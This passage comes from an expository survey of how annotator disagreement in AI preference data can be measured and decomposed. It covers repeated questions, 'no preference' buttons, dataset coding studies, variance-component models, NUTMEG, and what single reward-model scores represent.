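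Suppose Maria would prefer A on 90% of occasions and B on 10%. Her average score is 0.8. Tom would prefer A on 20% of occasions and B on 60%, and would have no strict preference on the remaining 20%, so his average is −0.4. Three quantities then describe a whole population:

- The average preference, μ, is the mean of these personal averages. It runs from −1, if everyone always prefers B, to +1, if everyone always prefers A.
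- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the personal averages, meaning the average squared distance between them and μ. It is 0 if everyone has the same personal average, however much each of them wavers, and 1 if two equal camps never waver.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is the average chance of a 0.

If half the population were like Maria and half like Tom, μ would be 0.2, τ would be 0.36 and α would be 0.1.

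When people must choose between A and B, the model assumes that anyone with no preference tosses a fair coin. These answers cancel out on average, so the chance of a vote for A is (1 + μ)/2. The population of Marias and Toms therefore votes 60–40, as does every other population with μ = 0.2, because the anonymous vote depends only on μ. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Anonymous forced choices identify μ, but they do not identify τ or α unless the vote is unanimous.

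They do set limits. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the possible values of τ and α are exactly the non-negative ones that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If someone has no strict preference on a fraction a of occasions, their personal average is at most 1 − a in absolute value. Averaging this bound over the population gives the limit on α. Squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its absolute value, so the mean of the squared personal averages is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² gives the limit on τ.

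Every combination inside the limits is possible. τ is 0 if all annotators are alike, and it reaches its upper limit if some annotators always prefer A, some always prefer B and the rest never have a preference. Mixing these two populations in different proportions produces every value of τ in between.

A 60–40 vote is consistent with any α from 0 to 0.8 and any τ from 0 to 0.96 − α. For a 50–50 vote, the possible values fill a triangle whose corners are the three worlds described earlier: everyone answers at random, two firm camps oppose each other, or nobody has a preference.

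This ambiguity matters for any decision that depends on the cause of the split. Suppose a developer wants a test that uses only anonymous votes to tell firm camps from random answering. Both cases produce the same data, so the test's chances of error in the two cases always add up to 1. For example, a test that always detects firm camps will also always report them when people answer at random.

### Asking the same person twice

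Suppose the developer asks the same annotator the question twice, and only the annotator's stable type connects the two answers. Each answer is scored +1 or −1, so their product is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. For an annotator whose average answer is m, the expected product is m × m. Averaged over the population, this is μ² + τ, because the mean of a squared quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance.

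Two answers from different annotators have an expected product of only μ × μ, so the difference between the two expected products is exactly τ.

Rates of disagreement are easier to read than products. An expected product equals 1 minus twice the chance that the two answers differ, which gives

rate at which two people disagree = (1 − μ²)/2

rate at which one person contradicts herself = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

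τ = 2 × (first rate − second rate)

In a 60–40 vote, two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The rest depends on how often people contradict themselves:

| Rate of self-contradiction | Persistent disagreement (τ) | Largest possible share with no strict preference (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

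At a self-contradiction rate of 0.10, persistent disagreement is 0.76 out of a possible 0.96, so most of the variation in votes comes from lasting differences between people. At a rate of 0.46, persistent disagreement is only 0.04. Annotators then contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, and a person's last vote helps very little in predicting their next one.

Repeated answers also put an upper limit on α. Someone with no preference who tosses a coin each time contradicts herself half the time, so α, the share of such answers, can be at most twice the rate of self-contradiction. (In the bottom row, the limit of 1 − |μ| is stricter.) We cannot tell from the repeats how close the true value is to the upper limit.

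Populations that are divided differently can have the same τ. A value of 0.76 could come from two camps, with about 61% of people leaning towards A and 39% towards B, in which everyone picks their usual answer about 95% of the time. It could also come from a population in which 50% always choose A, 30% always choose B and 20% toss a coin. In both populations, the vote is 60–40 and the rate of self-contradiction is 0.10.

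Answers from the kidney study allow a rough estimate of persistent disagreement. On the study's near-even pair, two different participants would disagree about half the time, while the average consistency of 86.4% implies a self-contradiction rate of at most about 0.25. If the repeated choices were independent in the way the model requires, persistent disagreement on that pair was at least about 0.5 out of a possible 1.

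### Adding a "no preference" button

The share of annotators with no strict preference, α, is easier to measure. If annotators are given a third button and always use it when they have no strict preference, α is the share who press it. The average preference, μ, is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B.

Suppose 45% choose A, 25% choose B and 30% press the third button. Then μ is 0.2 and α is 0.3. Without the third button, the undecided 30% would have split evenly between A and B, giving the familiar 60–40 result. The button alone doesn't show whether the 45% and the 25% would answer the same way next month, so τ could still be anything from 0 to 0.66.

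Each kind of question has a blind spot that the other covers, as the three worlds with a 50–50 vote make clear:

| Population | Forced vote | Rate of self-contradiction | Share pressing "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps never waver | 50–50 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Repeated forced choices cannot separate the waverers from the people with no preference, while the abstention button leaves the waverers mixed with the camps. Using both kinds of data identifies all three quantities.

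A single button still groups people who find the answers equally good with people who can't compare them or refuse to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for ties and for incomparable answers would reveal the share of each. This works only if annotators know which applies to them. Nadia might find that hard, since months of thought didn't settle philosophers' questions about her case.

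Offering the button on both occasions also shows whether the same people press it each time. Suppose 30% press it on each occasion. If they are the same people, they form a stable group without a preference. If everyone has a 30% chance of pressing it on any given day, there is no such group. The variance of people's personal chances of pressing the button is 0.21 in the first case and 0 in the second, and repeated use of the button identifies this variance. The survey about self-driving cars left open whether such a group existed.

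The model assumes that the button only reveals answers people already had in mind. But some annotators may press it to save effort, and others may avoid it because they think the developer is paying them to decide. The button could also change how people think about the question. Comparing randomly assigned groups with and without the button would partly test the model's assumptions. If they hold, splitting the undecided answers equally between A and B should reproduce the votes of the group that had to choose.

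### Choosing one answer out of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue that two buttons are too few, but they would add a third answer to choose from, to recover hidden preference types. In the model they use for the proof, a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its measurable features, such as relevance or style, and the weights differ from person to person.

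Single choices between two answers cannot recover how these weights vary across a population. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. Their preferences cancel out, so every pair of answers produces a 50–50 vote. A population that gave every feature a weight of zero would produce the same votes.

A third answer can break the tie. Imagine that the chatbot offers the daughter three replies: one that holds her to the promise, one that releases her from it, and a compromise. Give the replies the values +1, −1 and 0 on a feature for strictness about promises. In a divided population, half the people give strictness a weight of 2 and half give it −2. In an indifferent population, everyone gives it 0. Under the three-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the results are:

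| Population | Any two of the three replies | Hold to the promise | Compromise | Release from the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Indifferent | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The divided population largely avoids the compromise, which is nobody's most likely choice. No vote on two replies would have shown this.

Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem that economists proved in 2012 for the general result. If an unlimited number of people each make one choice among at least three options, the choices identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the options vary enough in their features, that people's weights are unrelated to the options they see, and that extreme weights are not too common. It also assumes that scores are linear in known features and that the standard formula describes the randomness in each choice. Whether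 the result extends to more general reward models is an open question.

One choice per person also cannot show whether the weights differ between people or within each person. Suppose a promise seems sacred to every annotator on some days and unreasonable on others. Single choices from many such annotators would also split 44–12–44. Offering three options can reveal opposite weights, but the developer has to question the same people again to learn whether they form stable groups.

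Chidambaram and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons identify a person's weights if that person answers a sufficiently varied set of them. But the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of weights, and a realistic reward model may have a great many weights.

They tested the three-option idea on simulated annotators with three made-up personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice among phrases from a personality test, and an algorithm then tried to learn a separate model for each personality type. With two phrases to choose from, the best models for the two opposed types predicted those types' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With three phrases, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both opposed types but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third type. Models given the true types and plenty of data reached 76% and 77% on the opposed types. The extra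 option helped where the theory predicted, but it closed only part of the gap to those models, even though the simulated annotators behaved as the choice formula assumes.

### From estimates to a decision

Saravanan and colleagues turn their quantities into a rule for handling a disputed question. A developer sets one threshold for α and another for τ, then proceeds as follows:

1. If α is above its threshold, query: collect richer feedback or hold back.
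2. If α is not above its threshold but τ is, personalise: let the system treat different people differently.
3. If neither is above its threshold, denoise: treat the variation as noise around a common answer.

With both thresholds at 0.15 and an α of 0.05, a 60–40 vote leads to personalisation if τ is 0.76 and to denoising if τ is 0.04. If α is 0.30, the result is a query regardless of τ. Saravanan and colleagues check α first as a precaution, because many answers without a strict preference suggest that the comparison itself needs attention.

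The order has a drawback. Suppose 20% of annotators have no preference, and the other 80% split evenly between two options and never change their answers. Persistent disagreement is then 0.80, the highest value possible with that many undecided people, yet the rule still leads to a query. Denoising can also be a mistake. Someone torn between a promise and her own health may pick A one week and B the next, and never press "no preference" because she cares a great deal about both. If most annotators are like her, τ and α are both low, and the rule misclassifies a real moral conflict as noise. The thresholds have to come from outside the model because they depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

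The paper also gives sample sizes that are large enough for the rule to work. Write Γ for the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, Q for the number of questions and δ for the acceptable chance of choosing a wrong action on any of them. For each question, it is enough to collect

- (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) pairs of repeated answers,
- (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) anonymous votes, and
- (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) answers with the "no preference" button available.

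For one question, a distance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, this means about 15,300 repeated pairs, 61,300 anonymous votes and 960 answers with the button. Nobody collects that much data on a single chatbot reply. But these sample sizes are guarantees for the worst case, and much smaller samples can separate clear cases. With 100 repeated pairs, the standard error of the average product is about 0.06 if the true τ is 0.76 in a 60–40 vote, and about 0.10 if it is 0.04. The two values of τ are 0.72 apart, so a developer with a reasonably accurate estimate of μ would rarely confuse them.

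Having very few anonymous votes causes a different problem. The simple estimate of τ, which is the average product of repeated answers minus the squared average vote, is too low on average by (1 − μ²) divided by the number of anonymous votes. With four votes on a 60–40 question, it is too low by 0.24 on average, enough to hide much real disagreement. A standard correction removes this bias if there are at least two votes.

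The paper's main experiment used three kinds of simulated question, built from the same constructions as the proofs. Their (τ, α) values were (0.02, 0.02), (0.35, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.35), for which the right actions were to denoise, personalise and query, respectively. All three kinds had the same set of vote shares. Each question received 512 anonymous votes, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and as many answers with the button as repeated pairs.

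A rule that used only the anonymous votes did about as well as guessing. With repeated answers added, the rule identified the questions that called for personalising but confused those that called for a query. With the button added instead, it identified the questions to query but confused the other two kinds. It reliably identified all three kinds only when it had both repeated answers and the button. The result confirms the algebra and suggests that the guaranteed sample sizes are much larger than necessary, but it doesn't show that real annotators behave like the model.

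### When repeated answers mislead

The repeat method requires an annotator's two answers to be independent once the annotator's type is fixed, and memory breaks this condition. Suppose people in a 60–40 vote would contradict themselves 46% of the time if they considered the question afresh, but half of them remember their earlier answer and repeat it. The measured contradiction rate falls to 23% and the estimate of τ rises from 0.04 to 0.50, so people who are mostly wavering appear to be substantially divided.

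Changes of opinion cause the opposite error. If two firm camps vote 60–40 and a tenth of the annotators change sides between the sessions, in equal numbers each way, the rate of self-contradiction is 10% and the estimate of τ is 0.76 instead of 0.96. Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to personalise a chatbot for years may care only about the views that last, but one who wants to know whether the public was divided on the day of the vote will underestimate the division.

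Varying the time between sessions only partly helps, because fading memory and changing opinions both make annotators contradict themselves more often as the gap grows. Developers can also swap the order of the answers and mix the repeated questions with new ones, which makes the repeats harder to recognise without giving people more time to change their minds. Attrition is also a problem if the annotators who return for a second session are more careful than those who drop out, because the consistency of those who return is then a poor guide to that of the rest.

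If people contradicted themselves in a 60–40 forced choice as often as participants in the study of sacrificial dilemmas crossed the midpoint (8% to 20%), τ would lie between 0.56 and 0.80. Measurements of how consistent people are remain scarce. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) observes that researchers check how well annotators agree with themselves far less often than how well they agree with each other. Citing Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), Shvets adds that self-agreement helps to separate inconsistency from real variation.

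Shvets measured how consistently one expert repeated a task that demands a lot of interpretation. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Shvets measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the segment boundaries, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the low figures.

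The study covers one expert reader and contains no preference questions, so its figures don't directly measure the consistency of votes on chatbot answers. It does give a reason not to apply a consistency rate from one task to another, since the same person in the same sessions was fairly steady on one judgement and unsteady on another. The expert's changes also followed a pattern in two of the three myths, where the expert often gave the same function to a stretch of text one step earlier or later than before. If preference answers shift together in a similar way, a hundred repeated questions to one annotator will contain less independent information than the formulas assume.

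The fair-coin assumption can also fail, because people without a preference may favour the first answer on the screen or the longer one. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer A, 30% prefer B, and 40% have no preference but choose A three times out of four. A then wins 60–40, though the people with a preference are evenly divided. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the size of this bias is unknown, anonymous votes no longer identify even μ. In a 60–40 vote, every vote for A might have come from someone with no preference, in which case everyone with a preference favoured B.

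Habits distort the repeat method even more. If nobody has a preference, but half the annotators always press the left button and half always press the right, no one contradicts herself. The estimate of τ is then 1, the same as if the annotators were split into two camps with firm, opposing preferences. Randomly swapping the positions of the answers makes these annotators' choices close to random. It doesn't help with annotators who settle ties by picking the longer answer, because swapping positions doesn't change which answer is longer. A "no preference" button works better for those annotators, if they use it.

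Repeating questions does not detect a stable misreading. If half the annotators always read "better" as "sounder" and pick A, while the other half always read it as "kinder" and pick B, all of them answer consistently and none presses "no preference", so τ is 1 and α is 0. Applying the three-way rule would then lead to personalisation, and the system would learn to give each user the kind of answer that matches how an annotator read one word of the instructions.

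## What disagreement in collected data consists of

Repeated questions and a "no preference" button can show that annotators disagree consistently, but not what they disagree about. To find that out, researchers have read the answers that divided annotators in real datasets or asked annotators to explain their choices.

### Length, format and unclear requests

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets made up mainly of requests from real chatbot users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between a person's two scores served as that person's preference. They counted a pair as divided if the annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators were divided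 on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so much of this division was missing from the data available for training models.

The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 divided pairs in each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 more from each to test it. The list has ten causes in four classes:

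| Class | Cause | Example of what divided people | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, describe one or act as one | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Headings or a numbered list | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
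| Response style | Complexity | How technically to explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Attempt a garbled sum or decline it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Help with a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | How to turn down a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
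| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | A wrong answer to a question in number theory | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. In both datasets, people disagreed about length more often than about anything else. Disputes with an obvious moral side appear mainly among the refusals, which could account for at most 45% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 8% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref's figure is probably higher because it takes some of its requests from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. A developer who collected only questions like the nursing-home one would presumably find a different mix of causes.

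Persistent disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a moral divide. Suppose answer A says the daughter must keep her promise and is 350 words long because it lists home care services, while answer B says she may break it and is 60 words long. People who like short answers may choose B now and again next month, whatever they think about promises, and the estimate of τ will count them as a group with different moral views.

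The right response also depends on the kind of disagreement. A preference for short answers may reflect a minor but genuine difference in values, since no fact about dementia would change it, and a length setting would satisfy both sides. Disagreement over an underspecified request comes from ignorance, because the annotators are guessing what an absent user wanted, and that user could settle the matter in one sentence.

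The coders had the answers and the votes but not the annotators' reasons. Almost any two answers differ in length, so a coder can easily pick verbosity as the cause of a disagreement. The three coders agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes (Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). With samples of 50 or 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of 8 to 11 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence shows that there were usually sensible grounds for disagreement, but not that these grounds decided the votes.

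Some annotators may not have read all of what they voted on. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to track people's reading and found that they tended to skip the last part of an answer, especially the answer they went on to reject. If answer B ends by recommending respite care, someone who stops early may vote differently from someone who finishes it because they missed that recommendation.

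Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two reward-model scores is a sign that people strongly disagreed about a pair of answers. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, models that give each answer a single score reached 0.40 to 0.49, no better than guessing. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better, at 0.55 to 0.65.

Language models that judge answers in place of human evaluators have the same weakness. One judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. On underspecified requests, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, but only 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification. Developers who rely on such scores will tend to pass over chatbots that ask for clarification.

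### Asking annotators whether they stand by their labels

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected reasons from the annotators themselves. The task was natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding. The annotator assumes one sentence is true and says whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). This task has little to do with moral values, but the procedure could work for other tasks.

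Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

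A label on a pair counts as an error if no annotator who gave it still endorses their own explanation for it. For example, one annotator had labelled a pair about Jesuits in Asia as entailment because "the speaker does not understand", a remark with no connection to either sentence. All four annotators rejected this explanation in the second round, including the one who wrote it. The annotators still endorsed 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, and 188 of the 500 pairs contained at least one error. With the errors removed, pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average, so much of the variation was legitimate by this standard.

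To measure how far the annotators agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two people's answers to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two annotators disagree on 10% of items. If there are two labels and they are equally common overall, expected disagreement is 50% and alpha is 0.80. If one of the two labels makes up 90% of all answers, expected disagreement is only 18% and alpha is 0.44. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend alpha when not every annotator has seen every item. For the inference task, where people could choose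 several labels, Weber-Genzel and colleagues used a distance that treats partly overlapping sets of labels as a smaller disagreement than sets with no overlap.

Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that their own annotators still endorsed, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted.

### Do peers remove mistakes or minority views?

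A filter based on other people's approval can raise alpha without correcting anything. Suppose that on every item three annotators firmly choose one label and the fourth firmly chooses the other, and that both labels are equally common overall, so alpha is about 0. If everyone approves only explanations for their own label, peer review deletes every dissenting label and alpha rises to 1, though nobody made a mistake. The real judges could accept an explanation as sensible without sharing its conclusion, which is an easier standard to meet, but there was still the same pressure against dissenting labels.

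The published counts allow a rough check. Peers rejected 332 explanations, but the people who wrote them still endorsed at least 146 (44%). "Neutral" labels contributed most, with writers still endorsing 92 of the 118 neutral explanations that peers rejected.

Peer review can discard a label that its annotator still holds, as happened with one disputed pair. The first sentence says that students of human misery can savour its underlying sadness, and the second says that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose "entailment" because "savour" implies delight, and stood by this a month later. Another annotator agreed, but two did not, so the label failed peer review. The only explanation that passed argued for "neutral", and its own author had already rejected it.

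Low approval from peers is still a useful warning sign. Of the 100 labels with the least support from peers, 47 were ones that the people who gave them later judged to be errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Using ratings of the same explanations by GPT-4, a language model from 2023, found 46. The people who gave the other 53 labels in the peers' list still defended them, so deleting all hundred would have removed slightly more defended labels than admitted mistakes.

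This is why it matters that Weber-Genzel and colleagues defined errors by the annotators' own judgments of their labels, not by their peers' judgments. But self-review misses any mistake that an annotator repeats, and because annotators reread their labels alongside everyone else's explanations, some may have given up a defensible reading under the majority's influence.

Bad instructions can also produce high agreement. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that classified television programmes by their violence and worked hard to get its coders to agree. It succeeded, but its scheme put a show of funny home videos in the same category as an action series about a Texas ranger.

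Annotators can also classify their own disagreements. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators compared their answers and sorted the differences into errors, subjective disagreements, and cases in which both answers were correct. They had initially given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. Much of the apparent disagreement arose because the form made annotators choose between answers that all of them would have accepted.

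### Splitting the variation into parts

A disagreement can also have several causes at once. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces it to the data, the task and the annotators. It gives the example of an ambiguous text that different groups of people systematically read in different ways, where both the text and the readers contribute to the disagreement.

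Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from psychology and survey research to separate such contributions. They imagine a hidden score that determines how likely annotator i is to label item j correctly on occasion t:

score = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j stands for the item's true label, β_j for how hard or ambiguous the item is, ρ_i for the annotator's general tendencies, and σ_ijt for passing influences such as tiredness. An S-shaped curve, like the one in the Bradley-Terry model, turns the score into a probability. For questions that may have no single right answer, Chew and colleagues replace μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is annotator i's lasting interpretation of item j. Persistent disagreement on an item then comes from ρ_i and δ_ij, while noise in one person's answers comes from σ_ijt.

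The difference between ρ and δ is easiest to see with ratings. Suppose Maria gives answers A and B to the nursing-home question 5 and 3 points. If Tom gives them 3 and 1, he is just stricter, and ρ accounts for the whole difference. If he gives them 1 and 3, his average is still two points below hers, but he also prefers B where she prefers A, and only δ can express that reversal. If they choose between A and B instead of rating them, Tom's strictness drops out because it lowers both ratings equally, but the reversal remains.

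These parts often cannot all be separated using the data. Both μ_j and β_j depend only on the item, so labels alone determine at most their sum. Separating δ_ij from σ_ijt requires the same person to label the same item more than once.

### Four annotators and a disputed conclusion

Chew and colleagues tried the method on the sentence pairs from the inference study. They first defined an error as a label that differed from the consensus, which was the label whose explanations had won the most approval. Error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they instead defined an error as a label that its own author later rejected, the pattern reversed, with standard deviations of 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. This means that a typical annotator would reject about 7% of their own labels, compared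 with about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical and about 2% for an annotator one standard deviation less self-critical.

Compared with other items, ambiguous items (those with more than one accepted label) had nine times the odds of an error under the first definition but only about two-thirds the odds under the second. The ninefold figure follows partly from the definitions, because the first one counts all but one of an item's accepted labels as errors. The lower figure suggests that people who departed from the consensus on an ambiguous item usually still found their own reading coherent.

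A third analysis asked what determines whether one annotator accepts another's explanation:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + item + judge + labeller + labeller–judge pair

The last term is the interaction. It is high for two people who accept each other's explanations more often than their general habits would predict. The constant corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 90%, and the estimates were as follows:

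| Source of variation | Variance | Acceptance rate one standard deviation below and above the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared truth does. The table only partly supports this. By their own criterion, if truths are individual, the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance, but both are much smaller. The largest figure is for the judges, and it may mostly reflect that some people say "makes sense" more readily than others.

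With only four judges, even that figure is very uncertain. For four draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about a third of the estimate to nearly 14 times the estimate, so we can't tell whether judges really varied more than items. Also, in four of the 16 pairs, people judged their own explanations, and if they were generally lenient towards their own work, that would raise the pair variance.

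The model has no term for how a particular judge reads a particular item, which is where a difference in values would appear, so this variation ends up in the unexplained variance. Unexplained variance makes up 58% of the total under the usual convention, which sets it at about 3.29 in a logistic model. The study also reports variation between two "trials", but these are two ways of scoring the same label. This figure does not measure within-person noise, because no judge answered the same item twice.

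The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. They say that components can be hard to tell apart in small studies, and that two annotators' consistent agreement does not prove that they share a legitimate perspective. Both may have learned the same shortcut or followed the same training examples.

Annotators' explanations help show why they label as they do. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the explanations from the same 500 pairs by type of reasoning, such as relying on background knowledge or noting that the text leaves something out. Three of the four annotators chose "neutral" more than half the time, and the fourth did so 44% of the time. In a second dataset with four annotators, agreement on the type of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 when all four gave the same label and 0.60 when they split two against two. So people may reason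 alike and still label differently, perhaps because one of them needs more evidence before choosing a label other than "neutral". The gap was wider in the original dataset, at 0.76 and 0.56.

### Careless annotators or a different group

When a few annotators dissent, a developer wants to know whether they are careless or speak for a group with a different view. Older methods estimate each annotator's reliability by assuming that every item has one correct label, so a minority that consistently disagrees looks incompetent. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a model of the same name that instead assumes every item has a separate correct label for each known group of annotators, such as an age group.

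An annotator gives the group's label with probability θ, which measures that person's reliability. Otherwise, the annotator picks a label by personal habit, which the researchers call spamming, whatever the reason for it. If ξ(a) is the chance that this habit produces label a, then

chance of choosing a = θ × (1 if a is the group's label, 0 if not) + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

Suppose two members of a small group both choose B, each has a θ of 0.8, and each picks A or B at random when spamming. Each therefore gives the group's label 90% of the time. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the two votes favour B as the group's label by 81 to 1. With a θ of 0.2, the same votes favour B by only 2.25 to 1. Votes for A from other groups don't count against B. In practice, the model has to estimate θ, ξ and the groups' labels together from each person's answers across many items.

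The main tests simulated 150 annotators in two groups, with four-fifths of them in the larger group, and 500 items with five annotations each. NUTMEG's reliability estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct label. NUTMEG recovered most of the smaller group's labels without losing much accuracy on the larger group's. But it overestimated the disagreement when the groups truly disagreed on very few items.

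Smaller groups require more annotations per item. Reaching 92% accuracy took five for a group that supplied 30% of annotators and more than 15 for a group that supplied 10%. Five randomly drawn annotators would include nobody from the smaller group on about 59% of items. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of simply collecting more annotations.

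The researchers tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people who had reported their gender, age, race and education. They trained classifiers to predict each group's answers. Cleaning the data with NUTMEG improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. When the researchers read the offensiveness examples, they found many subjective cases, such as encouragement in vulgar language, where opinions did not divide by group.

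NUTMEG's main weakness is that it protects a minority from the majority only if someone has already identified that minority as a group. If most people in Maria's age group think the daughter may break her promise, NUTMEG will treat Maria's consistent disagreement as unreliability.

### What each method takes for granted

Each method detects some causes by assuming something about the others:

| Method | Causes it can detect | What it must assume |
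|---|---|---|
| Coding of disputed pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | Visible differences in style, unclear requests, errors in the answers | The differences that coders notice are the ones that moved the votes |
| Explanations with self-review (Weber-Genzel and colleagues) | Slips that annotators recognise as mistakes | People drop mistakes and keep sound readings |
| Variance components (Chew and colleagues) | Difficult items, strict or lenient people, pairs who tend to agree | There are enough people and repeated answers to separate the parts |
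| Group labels (Ivey and colleagues) | Unreliable annotators, systematic differences between known groups | Everyone in a group has the same view |

None of these methods can tell a false belief from a difference in values. Some developers nonetheless treat any disagreement that remains after filtering out errors as genuine. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way of training reward models that discards logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats the remaining variation as real subjective ambiguity. But an annotator who wrongly believes that nursing homes speed up dementia can label consistently, and the filter would keep those labels.

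Written explanations can at least reveal such a belief. For example, an annotator might write that the father would decline faster in a home. But the judges in the inference study decided only whether an explanation made sense for its label, and this one would make sense as a reason for keeping the promise even if the belief were false.

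## Reward models that predict a spread of values

An ordinary reward model gives each nursing-home answer a single score, which can't show that people disagreed about it. Some researchers therefore train reward models to predict a range of values for each answer. The approach used here comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who first worked out what a single score means when hidden context affects the votes.

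### What a single score stands for

Suppose each answer has a value for each person, people always vote for the answer they value more, and the model never learns who voted. Training must combine everyone's values into one score per answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers in a two-way vote. The proof assumes unlimited votes, with every pair of answers equally common, and scores that can take any value.

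This is because, at the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one, leaving aside a small correction that some developers add to keep scores from growing too large. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted average is higher, and therefore so is its real average.

With only two answers, the Borda count is just majority rule. In the college-admissions example, 80% of the chatbot's customers come from high-income families and find information about a grant for low-income students slightly annoying. The other 20% need it badly. These invented values fit the story:

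| Customers | Share | Value of an answer that mentions the grant | Value of an answer that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 5.2 | 4.0 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but it loses the vote 80–20. The reward model therefore scores the answer without the grant about 1.4 points higher, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

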